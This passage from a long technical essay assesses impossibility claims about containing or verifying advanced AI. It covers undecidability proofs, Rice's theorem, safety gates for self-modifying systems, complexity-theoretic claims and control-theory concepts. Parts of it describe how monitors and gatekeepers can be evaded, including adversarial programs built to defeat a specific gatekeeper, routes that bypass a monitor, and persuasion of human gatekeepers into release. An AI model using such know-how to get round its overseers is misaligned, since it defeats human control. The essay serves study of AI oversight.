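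Both versions illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape, among all machines with the same number of states that eventually stop. The best five-state machine known at the time printed 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that it was a busy beaver until an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, did so in 2024. The journal version adds that the problem can be solved for any given number of states, but only by methods whose complexity grows without limit. No single method covers all sizes, so the order of quantifiers matters here too. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with many more states, would be harder still to inspect. But size alone does not make a program hard to judge, since a million-line program that only prints text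 is easy to judge.

The publicity claimed more than the theorem proves. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, correctly explained that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, but its title rules out control of any kind. Pearson (2016), in *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible*, quoted Alfonseca's belief that it "would not be feasible" to make sure a superintelligence never harms humans. This prediction about every superintelligence does not follow from the proof.

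### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge worried that readers would conclude that AI safety work was pointless. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved far more complicated software correct, including an operating system. Yampolskiy had already noted the same limit, writing that the preprint proves its result "but only for arbitrary programs".

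This reply is right, but choosing a particular program is not always enough. HaltHarm is a particular program with fixed code, and still no procedure can decide which inputs lead to harm. The engineer has to choose a program whose behaviour people can prove things about.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would not be such a program. Their Assumption 2 states that R must be able to simulate every Turing machine on every input, and that R's programming language includes HarmHumans. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It also discusses Turing's remark, quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People can in principle carry out any program, but they choose what to compute for reasons, so CSER does not consider them unpredictable in principle.

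A program can also satisfy the assumption and still be easy to control. One example is a program that runs any T on any I in isolation and never calls HarmHumans. It can simulate every Turing machine, and its language includes the harmful operation, but its code shows that it is harmless on every input. Simulating arbitrary computations is an obstacle to control only if the AI's harmful actions can depend on how those computations end. Both this program and HaltHarm satisfy the assumption. No single controller can tell whether each run of every such program is harmful, but some of these programs have a controller of their own that works.

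Alfonseca and colleagues answer the proposal that designers should restrict the AI. They accept that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used for train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because such a machine would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these capabilities to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

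The point about language is weak, because people write plenty of easily verified programs in Turing-complete languages. The point about usefulness is stronger, because AI agents already write and run programs that no designer chose in advance. A designer could require every such program to come with a proof, but nobody knows how much an AI could still do under that rule. The remaining dispute is therefore about engineering, and the halting problem cannot settle it. CSER accepts that complex programs can be hard to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk".

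### Does Rice's theorem apply?

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. They rely on Rice's theorem, which they say covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, giving "harm humans" as an example. That description is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of the function a machine computes.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) formalizes this difference. A trait is any set of Turing machines. It is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Fox proves that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic trait, which is Rice's theorem in new terms. Some syntactic traits, such as having exactly ten states, are decidable, and others are not.

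Fox's proof that some syntactic traits are undecidable gets the order of quantifiers wrong. It considers the trait of having *n* states and halting on every input. It assumes that for each *n* some program decides this trait, then uses a single program that works for every *n*. But if the tape alphabet is fixed, there are only finitely many machines with *n* states, so for each *n* some finite table gives the right answers. The conclusion is still true, and can be proved with a different trait, that of having an even number of states and halting on a blank tape. A program that decided this trait could be used to decide whether any machine halts on a blank tape, because we can first add an unused state to any machine with an odd number of states.

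Fox argues that many of the traits people want in an AI are syntactic. Intelligence, for example, seems to require speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies were the same. Containment, as Fox defines it, requires that a machine not reveal dangerous information in its output or while it is computing. Suppose M is contained, and N writes a dangerous secret on its tape, erases it and then does whatever M does. The two machines compute the same function, but anyone watching N's tape can read the secret. Containment in this sense is therefore syntactic, so Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable.

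*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes the opposite view. It applies Rice's theorem to alignment on the ground that "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". But what a system does includes more than the function it computes. For example, N writes a secret and erases it, and neither action is part of that function.

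Fox's objection defeats the appeal to Rice's theorem but not the HaltHarm proof, which does not use that theorem. A direct reduction from the halting problem works for both semantic and syntactic traits, provided that a program can run an arbitrary computation without violating the requirement and then violate it. For example, a machine could run T on I and then output a dangerous secret. If running T reveals nothing, the machine is contained exactly when T never halts on I, so containment is undecidable even under Fox's definition. To avoid this, the definition would have to count the computation as a possible leak, for instance because an observer can see the whole tape and T might write the secret there.

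Fox leaves open whether containment is decidable but expects that it is not. One of his reasons is a set of experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five cases. Those experiments are evidence about how easily people can be persuaded and have no bearing on decidability.

Pérez-Acle proves a theorem that falls between Rice's theorem and the direct reduction. He judges programs by the events an observer can see, including forbidden operations and published values as well as final answers. Suppose a rule permits some programs and forbids others on this basis. The rule must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever silently, meaning without any visible event. Take any program *q* that the rule treats the opposite way, and write a new program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like *q* if T stops. The rule treats the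 new program the same way as the silent one exactly when T never stops, so no procedure can confirm every program that the rule treats that way. The argument works for every such rule, but only if programs can compute silently.

### Why a violation is easier to establish than safety

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, also avoid Rice's theorem, because an escape is an event in a program's run and not a property of the function it computes. They write Viol(P, *x*, *s*) to mean that program P, given input *x*, has violated the requirement within *s* steps. Anyone can check this by running P for *s* steps. The two claims people care about are then:

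- P is unsafe: ∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(P, *x*, *s*).
- P is safe: ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(P, *x*, *s*).

Logicians call the claim that a program is unsafe Σ₁, because a single example can prove it, consisting of an input and a number of steps that produce a violation. The claim that a program is safe is Π₁. It covers every input and every number of steps, so no finite list of passed tests can prove it. A systematic search will eventually find a violation in any unsafe program. No procedure can likewise confirm the safety of every safe program, because running it alongside the search would decide safety, which Kang and Kim prove by reduction to be undecidable.

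The reduction depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that some program Q is unsafe. The second is that a simulation run before Q neither violates the safety requirement nor prevents Q from violating it afterwards. A time limit can make the second assumption false, because a long simulation may delay Q past the deadline.

Some requirements are worse, because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle considers one such requirement, that every customer eventually gets an answer. When customer *n* arrives, one program simulates T for *n* steps and answers unless T has stopped by then. It answers every customer exactly when T never stops, so a procedure that confirmed compliance would also confirm that T runs forever. A second program answers each customer only after T stops. It leaves customers unanswered exactly when T never stops, so a procedure that confirmed violations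 would also confirm that T runs forever.

Kang and Kim prove that even a powerful AI that searches for violations cannot overcome the limit on safety claims. They consider a proposer, which suggests possible violations, and a verifier, which checks each one. The proposer can be any computable method, from an ordered list of all inputs to a model trained on every known attack. A computable rule decides how many suggestions to try before stopping. Every violation the pair reports is real, but it also reports "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

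The pair must miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and check that first. The pair and the table together would then decide which programs are unsafe, which no computable method can do. A better proposer still finds more violations within the same budget, but failing to find any doesn't guarantee that a program is safe. The result also doesn't show how many of the missed programs anyone would ever write, or whether a particular program is among them.

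Interrupting a program avoids the need to prove that the program is safe, but Kang and Kim point out that it requires a different guarantee. A monitor blocks only what passes through it, so someone has to show that every route to the outside passes through the monitor. Engineers can check the routes one by one if they can list them all. Otherwise, the guarantee is again a claim about all cases.

A proof can show that a program is safe on every input without checking each one. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, adds or subtracts any even number its user enters, and performs a forbidden action if the counter ever reads 7. The user can enter infinitely many sequences of numbers, so testing cannot cover them all. But 0 is even, and adding or subtracting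 an even number keeps the counter even. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reads 7, and the program never performs the forbidden action, whatever the user enters.

There is no general rule for when to give up searching for a proof like this. Unsafe programs have no safety proof, and in any fixed consistent theory some safe programs have none either. For this reason, Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

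## Do the results still hold for finite machines and time limits?

HaltHarm defeats every checker only because the computation inside it may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. Real computers have limits on both. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, anyone can find out which by watching it for 2ᵐ steps. Some researchers conclude that such limits make AI verifiable, but others offer proofs that seem to show that finite machines are no easier to verify.

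### Models that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes the same main argument. The titles don't contradict each other, because the first refers to arbitrary programs and the second to programs built to halt.

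The argument assumes a judge, a program that takes an input and the model's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. The model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it always stops. If its inputs have *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ of them, and a checker can run the model on each one and then run the judge on the output. For *L* = 20, that takes about a million runs. For *L* = 300, which is less than 40 characters of text, it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which nobody could finish. Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is therefore decidable but intractable. They suggest checking regions of inputs on which the network is linear, which helps if there are few enough regions and the judge can handle a whole region at once.

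Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter that passes each of the model's outputs to the judge and replaces any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts, such as a refusal. Each use requires one extra call to the judge, and the combined system is aligned by construction. The controller can now alter outputs, a power it lacked when it only classified systems. Melo and colleagues require the model to stop, because otherwise the judge may never receive an output. This requirement matters only if the system has to answer, since a model that never stops gives no bad answers.

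The proof assumes that a judge already exists, and Melo and colleagues say that writing one is the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time can miss harm that builds up. If a bank forbids paying anyone more than $1,000 a day, a judge that checks each payment separately will accept ten payments of $900 to the same person. Melo and colleagues compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that block harmful outputs. These work similarly, but their judge is learned from data and comes with no proof.

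They also describe an infinite set of systems that need no individual checking. They build these systems from a finite number of components that people have proved aligned, using a finite number of ways to combine them that preserve alignment. Every finite combination is then aligned, and a program can list them all. Whether a way of combining components preserves alignment depends on the requirement. If two programs each return a number between 0 and 1, the result of running one after the other is also in that range. But two programs that each change a patient's dose by at most one unit can together change it by two.

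When an agent calls a language model in a loop, nothing guarantees that it will ever stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest an objective of the form *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and the cost *C* of running for time *t* eventually exceeds every possible reward. The counter guarantees stopping, but the objective does so only if the system really pursues that objective, which is what the alignment check was meant to establish.

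Melo and colleagues go further and claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true in their example, where all inputs have the same length, but halting alone is not enough. Pérez-Acle gives a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program T for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 if and only if T never stops, so no checker can decide for every program of this kind whether it always outputs 0. A fixed time limit solves this problem. A program that has to stop within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input, so a checker can test everything it can do in a finite number of runs.

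### One finite machine or all of them

The paper that applied Rice's theorem to alignment rejects this finite strategy, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, meaning finite collections of objects with relations between them. Five computers and a list of which can send messages to which form one such structure. A requirement might be that every computer can reach at least one other. The two questions to distinguish are:

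- Given a finite structure and a requirement, does the structure meet the requirement? A program can always answer this by going through the objects.
- Given only a requirement, does every finite structure meet it? Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can always answer this for requirements written in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

Finite structures can be of any size, so there are infinitely many of them. If one violates a given requirement, a search will eventually find it, but no procedure can confirm every requirement that they all meet. Safety claims about programs have the same pattern, except that the search goes through a program's steps instead of structures.

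Melo and colleagues answer the first kind of question, about one given network, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns the second, so both results can be true. The paper that uses the theorem accepts that checking a single finite structure is decidable. It objects that such a check does not cover all possible hardware, but someone deploying one system on one machine does not need it to. Even when a guarantee must cover all hardware, it may still be possible to find a proof, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every requirement. For example, one short argument shows that the program that adds and subtracts even numbers never produces 7 on machines of any size.

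### Does self-modification require checking every machine?

One reason to ask about all finite machines is that an advanced AI might rewrite itself, so a check of its current version would not cover later ones. On fixed hardware, self-modification makes no difference in principle, because the program's code occupies some of the machine's *m* bits and every version it could become is already among the 2ᵐ states.

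If the AI can add memory without limit, however, it may pass through infinitely many versions, and whether all of them are safe can be undecidable. Suppose version *n* runs a program T for *n* steps, does harm if T has stopped by then, and is safe otherwise. Each version is easy to check, but all of them are safe exactly when T never stops, so checking them all means deciding whether T stops, which is the halting problem. This argument does not use Trakhtenbrot's theorem, because the versions form one particular sequence and not the set of all finite machines.

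The same paper claims that no program can determine, from a system known to be safe, whether its next version will be safe. But its theorem is about whether the present and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. In the paper's example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the modification always produces a program that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, which is easy to predict. No program can decide whether the present version is safe, but the claim assumes that this is already known.

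The claim is true for some other kinds of self-modification. For any T, a harmless program could contain T's code and replace itself with HaltHarm for T, so the next version is harmful exactly when T stops. The difficulty comes from letting the system turn into an arbitrary program, which a developer can forbid.

Developers can also check each change before it takes effect. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models self-improvement as a sequence of proposed changes that a gate accepts or rejects. At step *n* the gate accepts a harmful change with probability δₙ and a beneficial one with probability TPRₙ. The paper requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which bounds the total risk, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. If every proposed change is harmful and the gate accepts each with a probability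 of 1 percent, it has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of the first 100. If δₙ is instead 1 percent divided by *n*², the total risk stays below 1.7 percent however many changes follow. The paper proves both impossibility results and constructive ones about meeting the two conditions together. In both cases the gate judges one change at a time, so the model doesn't require a check of all finite machines.

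*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a program that checks every state of a bounded model of a self-improving system to confirm that no action bypasses the safety controls. That property held through six further releases, and the developers built deliberately broken models to show that the check can fail. This is good evidence that people can repeat a finite check as a system changes. The check does not cover harm an agent could do through actions the controls permit, or behaviour the model leaves out.

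### What a time limit makes possible

Time limits matter for more than forbidden actions. Pérez-Acle compares three requirements, asking for each whether some procedure can confirm every violation and whether some procedure can confirm every case of compliance.

| Requirement | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? | With a limit of *T* steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no | both decidable |
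| Confidentiality: publish the same values whichever of two secrets the program received | no | no | both decidable |
| Response: eventually answer every input | no | no | both decidable for finitely many inputs |

In the confidentiality case, an outsider sees which values the program publishes and in what order, but not when. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it first runs another program, T, and publishes 0 only if T stops. The program leaks its secret exactly when T never stops, so no procedure can confirm every leak. Now suppose a program instead runs T and then publishes its secret. The secret stays confidential exactly when T never stops, so no procedure can confirm every case of confidentiality either.

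Pérez-Acle proves a general rule behind the table. A procedure can confirm that a program meets a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of what the program does establishes compliance, whatever the program does later. Such a record can establish that a program calls the audit program on input 0, but not that it never deletes a file, because it might delete one later. He advises people to write requirements that a finite record can establish where they can. The advice is useful, but calling an auditor does not by itself prevent harm, so the confirmable requirement may be weaker than the one people wanted.

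With a limit of *T* steps, a checker can decide all three requirements by running the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case:

1. Suppose a checker D always correctly decides whether a program performs the forbidden operation within *T* steps.
2. Write a program *d* that runs D on *d*'s own code and waits for the verdict.
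3. If the verdict is "permitted", *d* performs the forbidden operation. If it is "forbidden", *d* does nothing.
4. If the verdict arrives early enough for *d* to act within *T* steps, it is wrong either way.
5. So D must take about *T* steps to judge *d*.

"About" allows for the extra time needed to run one program inside another, which on ordinary computers multiplies the running time by a constant. The program *d* can be short because it needs to contain only D and the number *T*, and even a trillion takes just 40 bits. Reading the code in advance therefore cannot always be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if it comes up, so a faster checker must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

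Limited memory has a similar effect. A program with *m* bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, so within 2ᵐ steps it must repeat one and start to loop. If it has not violated the safety requirement by then, it never will. Its safety is therefore decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some of these programs, any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. Melo and colleagues want designers to limit systems to a number of steps such as 2⁸⁰, which is far smaller than the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with a million bits. Even then, a million computers each doing a billion steps a second would need about 38 years to do 2⁸⁰ steps.

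Melo and colleagues also say that checking a computer takes a much larger one, which would then need a still larger one to check it. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. It doesn't need much more, because it can run a program with *m* bits of memory on one input alongside a counter that goes up to 2ᵐ, and the counter takes only another *m* bits or so. Time is the main obstacle, because each bit added to the program's memory can double the time the check takes.

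### Which programs a gatekeeper can admit

The budget theorem does not apply to a gatekeeper that need not admit every harmless program. Pérez-Acle shows that the set of programs such a gatekeeper admits must be decidable if it always has to reach a verdict, but only confirmable if it may wait indefinitely for evidence. Flipping coins does not help a gatekeeper that must never admit a harmful program, because a gatekeeper without coins could use any sequence of flips that leads to admission as evidence that the program is harmless.

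The task becomes impossible again if the gatekeeper's obligations are too broad. Suppose it must admit every harmless program from one customer but may reject any program from the others. It can then reject infinitely many harmless programs, but it still cannot succeed, because admitting all of that one customer's harmless programs and none of the harmful ones would require a general method for confirming that programs are safe.

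Every gatekeeper that admits no harmful program has to reject the program that searches for its own admission. Pérez-Acle proves that this program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the gatekeeper's checking code, however long that code is. He built such programs for four simple gatekeepers, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, and each was between 938 and 949 characters longer than the gatekeeper's code. Making a gatekeeper somewhat larger than the programs it judges therefore doesn't rule out such examples, since every larger gatekeeper has its own.

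### How random programs behave

Each of those programs is written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

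To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, he generated 2.2 million random ones, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only about 1.6 percent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden happened. These are the results for programs of 24 instructions, where the test did worst:

| Steps tested | Unsafe programs wrongly permitted |
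|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2 percent |
| 16 | 2.9 percent |
| 32 | 0.2 percent |

Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Even the 8-step test wrongly permitted only about half a percent of all 24-instruction programs, because so few were unsafe. For programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 rather than a sample, and every unsafe one performed a forbidden operation within six steps.

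Random programs rarely delay a violation for long, because that takes a loop that counts for many steps and then leads to the forbidden operation, and random instructions seldom form one. An adversary can write such a loop and make it run longer than any fixed test. For this reason Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical".

The error rates may still be too low. He left out programs whose behaviour his reference methods could not settle, and these likely include very late violations. The rates also describe random instructions, and he says they do not estimate how deployed agents behave. Programs written by an AI have far more structure than random ones, with many long loops, even if nobody intends to deceive the gatekeeper.

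The results for confidentiality differed from those for safety. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no leaks, but longer tests did not eliminate false alarms. With tests of 64 steps or more, between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of confidential programs still failed, depending on their length. At the two long limits that Pérez-Acle examined, every false alarm came from a program that published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run could have published more values than the other whenever the test stopped. A more lenient test could accept two sequences when the shorter one matches the start of the longer one, but it would also permit a program that reveals its secret by ceasing to publish.

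### Why coNP-complete does not mean exponential

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Yao claims that verifying a sufficiently expressive AI is coNP-complete and takes exponential time, but proving that it is coNP-complete would not prove that it takes exponential time.

A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check that quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in coNP.

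Yao proves that deciding whether an AI is safe on every input is coNP-complete. For any formula with *m* true-or-false variables, one can build an AI with *m*-bit inputs that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. This AI is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for every choice of values, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. The safety problem is itself in coNP because a single unsafe input lets a checker confirm quickly that an AI is not safe. Yao's proof works if the system can represent every such formula and a checker can run it quickly on any one input.

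It does not follow that verification takes exponential time, because nobody has proved that P and NP are different. If they are equal, coNP also equals P, and a fast method for verification exists. Even a proof that they differ would rule out only methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of *n*, and not one that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps. For *n* = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. An exponential bound needs a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture about how hard such formulas are to solve. The paper that relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem makes the same mistake with PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. It assumes that P and PSPACE differ and infers that some checks take exponential time.

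Pérez-Acle's budget theorem does not depend on any such conjecture. His program *d* defeats every faster checker, and the number of steps *T* is exponential in the number of bits needed to write *T*. But that theorem is about predicting long runs, whereas Yao's systems answer quickly on each input and the difficulty comes from the number of inputs.

Yao also gives an argument from cryptography, which assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. These are functions whose outputs nobody can efficiently tell from random ones without a secret key. Their existence is also unproven, and would imply that P and NP differ. Yao builds an AI that acts catastrophically whenever the first bit of such a function's output is 1, and concludes that any circuit that verifies the AI must be exponentially large. But the AI acts catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would all miss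 it only about once in a million times.

The conclusion also gets the order of quantifiers wrong. Yao defines the difficulty of verifying an AI as the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether that AI is safe. For any single AI, a tiny circuit that always gives the same answer is enough, just as a fixed answer is enough for any single instance of the halting problem. A meaningful lower bound would have to apply to one circuit that works for many AIs.

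Yao says that the difficulty remains when society tolerates a small error rate, such as one in a billion. But the reduction covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of m bits, which a single unsafe input would exceed. For a tolerance of one in a billion, the reduction therefore applies only to inputs of at most 29 bits. There are about 537 million inputs of 29 bits, and a computer can check them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble actual use. Deciding exactly whether the error rate is within the tolerance may still be hard in borderline cases.

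*The Alignment Trap* also claims, in two further theorems, that safe systems are extremely rare. The first assumes that exactly one of the 2 to the power 2ᵐ functions from *m* bits to a single bit is safe. If safety only required avoiding one output on one input, half of these functions would be safe. The second theorem is that the robustly safe settings of a neural network's parameters have zero volume. Its proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters. But then a network with more than the required margin stays safe under every small enough change, so the safe settings around it have positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear systems (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold.

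Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals would look for the rare inputs and loopholes that a checker misses. This is a good reason not to rely on Pérez-Acle's random programs. But if a gatekeeper refuses every program it cannot verify in time, an AI that makes its programs hard to check only gets more of them refused. The gatekeeper would also refuse useful programs that are too hard to verify in time, and neither Yao's theorems nor Pérez-Acle's simulations measure how common these are among the programs that AI agents write.

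## Does control theory already supply the missing definitions?

Control theory has exact definitions for several concepts that are left vague in arguments about AI. Proofs about programs are mostly about whether a checker can find out what a system will do. Control theory is the mathematics of whether someone can bring a system to a desired state, which is the more common question for engineers who design autopilots and power grids.

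The state of a system is everything about its present condition that affects its future. An input is something the controller can set at each step, and an output is something the controller can measure. An outcome is reachable from a given starting state if some sequence of inputs leads there. A system is controllable if every outcome of interest is reachable from every starting state.

### Kalman's rank test

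The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple test of controllability for linear systems, which follow the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t).

Here x is the state, written as a list of numbers, and u is the input. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and the matrix B determines how the input affects the state.

Take a cart on a track, with its position and velocity as the state, and let A = [[1,1],[0,1]]. At each step the cart's velocity is added to its position, and the velocity stays the same unless an input changes it. If B = (0,1), the input changes the velocity, as an engine does. After two steps the state is

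x(2) = A² x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1).

The controller chooses u(0) and u(1), so it can shift the result along the directions AB = (1,1) and B = (0,1). These directions aren't parallel, so combining them gives every pair of numbers, and the controller can get from any position and velocity to any other in two steps. From rest at position 0, for example, the inputs 5 and −3 bring the cart to position 5 with velocity 2.

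If B = (1,0) instead, the input changes the position but not the velocity. Then AB = (1,0), the same as B, and multiplying by A again gives the same vector. A cart that starts with velocity 1 will always have velocity 1.

For a state made of *n* numbers, Kalman's test forms a matrix by placing B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions among its columns, is *n*. The first cart's matrix has rank 2, so that cart is controllable, while the second's has rank 1, so it is not. The test assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, that nothing else disturbs the system, and that the equation describes it correctly.

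### What the controller has to see

Suppose the controller's sensors report y(t) = C x(t). The system is observable if these outputs, together with the known inputs, determine the state it started in. A sensor that reads the cart's position is enough, because the difference between two readings gives the velocity, but the position can't be determined from velocity readings alone. As in Kalman's test, we stack the rows C, CA and so on, and count the independent ones. For the position sensor the rows are (1,0) and (1,1), so the rank is 2. For the velocity sensor both rows are (0,1), so the rank is 1.

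Swapping the rows and columns of A and C turns the observability test into the controllability test for a new system, which has the swapped A as its A and the swapped C as its B. Control theorists call this new system the dual of the original, and a system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, infers from duality that "state controllability is impossible without observability". This doesn't follow, because duality relates the controllability of one system to the observability of a different one. If we remove every sensor from the cart with an engine, C becomes (0,0) and the cart is unobservable. But Kalman's test uses only A and B, so the cart is still controllable, and the inputs 5 and −3 still take it from rest at 0 to the same place as before.

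A controller without sensors fails if it doesn't know where the cart started. Two carts at rest at positions 0 and 1 stay exactly 1 apart if they receive the same inputs, so no fixed sequence brings both to position 5. Controllability requires only that each start have its own sequence of inputs, whereas a blind controller needs a single sequence that works for every start. The two-state system with the unseen start had the same difference in the order of quantifiers.

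Feedback means choosing each input in response to what the sensors show. It needs information about the state, but not always full observability. Consider x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t), again with no sensor. A controller that applies the input 2 at every step brings the state towards 4 from any start, because the distance from 4 halves each time. After ten steps, less than 0.1 percent of the original distance remains. The controller can ignore the starting state because its effect dies out. In general, feedback from the outputs can stabilise a linear system exactly when the parts of the state that the sensors miss and the parts that the inputs cannot influence all die out by themselves.

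### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby's game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* leads to a different limit. The rows of the table are now disturbances, and the columns are the responses of a regulator that observes the disturbance before responding. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in a column.

With 10 disturbances and 5 responses, any one outcome appears at most five times in the table, once per column. The regulator can therefore turn at most five disturbances into the same outcome, so the ten disturbances produce at least two different outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses produce at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

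He also expressed it as a limit on communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety is 10 million bits a day, so the general cannot achieve complete regulation. Complete regulation means holding the outcome constant, however, and a general who only wants to avoid defeat can accept many different outcomes. The calculation therefore doesn't show by itself that people cannot control an AI that produces far more than they can read.

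An off switch also violates Ashby's assumption. It is a column in which every entry is "off", so a single response deals with all ten disturbances. Ashby allowed for this by lowering the minimum to *r*/(*kc*) when an outcome can appear *k* times in a column. We can't use the law to determine whether a particular AI has a switch that always works, because that is a fact about the AI's table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers.

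Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the theorem from which Yampolskiy inferred that people cannot control what they cannot model. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as small as possible. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event with different actions that lead to different outcomes.
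2. Moving some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy.
3. The regulator was supposed to be optimal, so all the actions it uses for a given event must lead to the same outcome.
4. Keep one of those actions for each event and discard the others. The regulator is just as good and simpler, and its action is now a function of the event.

That function is the "model". A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has one, and so does a person who always presses the off switch, although a constant function contains no knowledge of the system. Conant and Ashby also accept that an unnecessarily complex optimal regulator need not be a model. "Optimal" does not mean desirable either, since an autopilot that crashes every flight in the same way has an outcome entropy of zero and is therefore optimal.

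John Wentworth argues in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that the claim is false if a model has to reconstruct the system's variables internally, and he offers a modified theorem with conditions under which a regulator must contain such a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point to artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different result, about how an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully. None of this supports Yampolskiy's inference, because a simple rule for reacting to an AI would count as a model in the sense Conant and Ashby proved necessary.

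### When some events cannot be blocked

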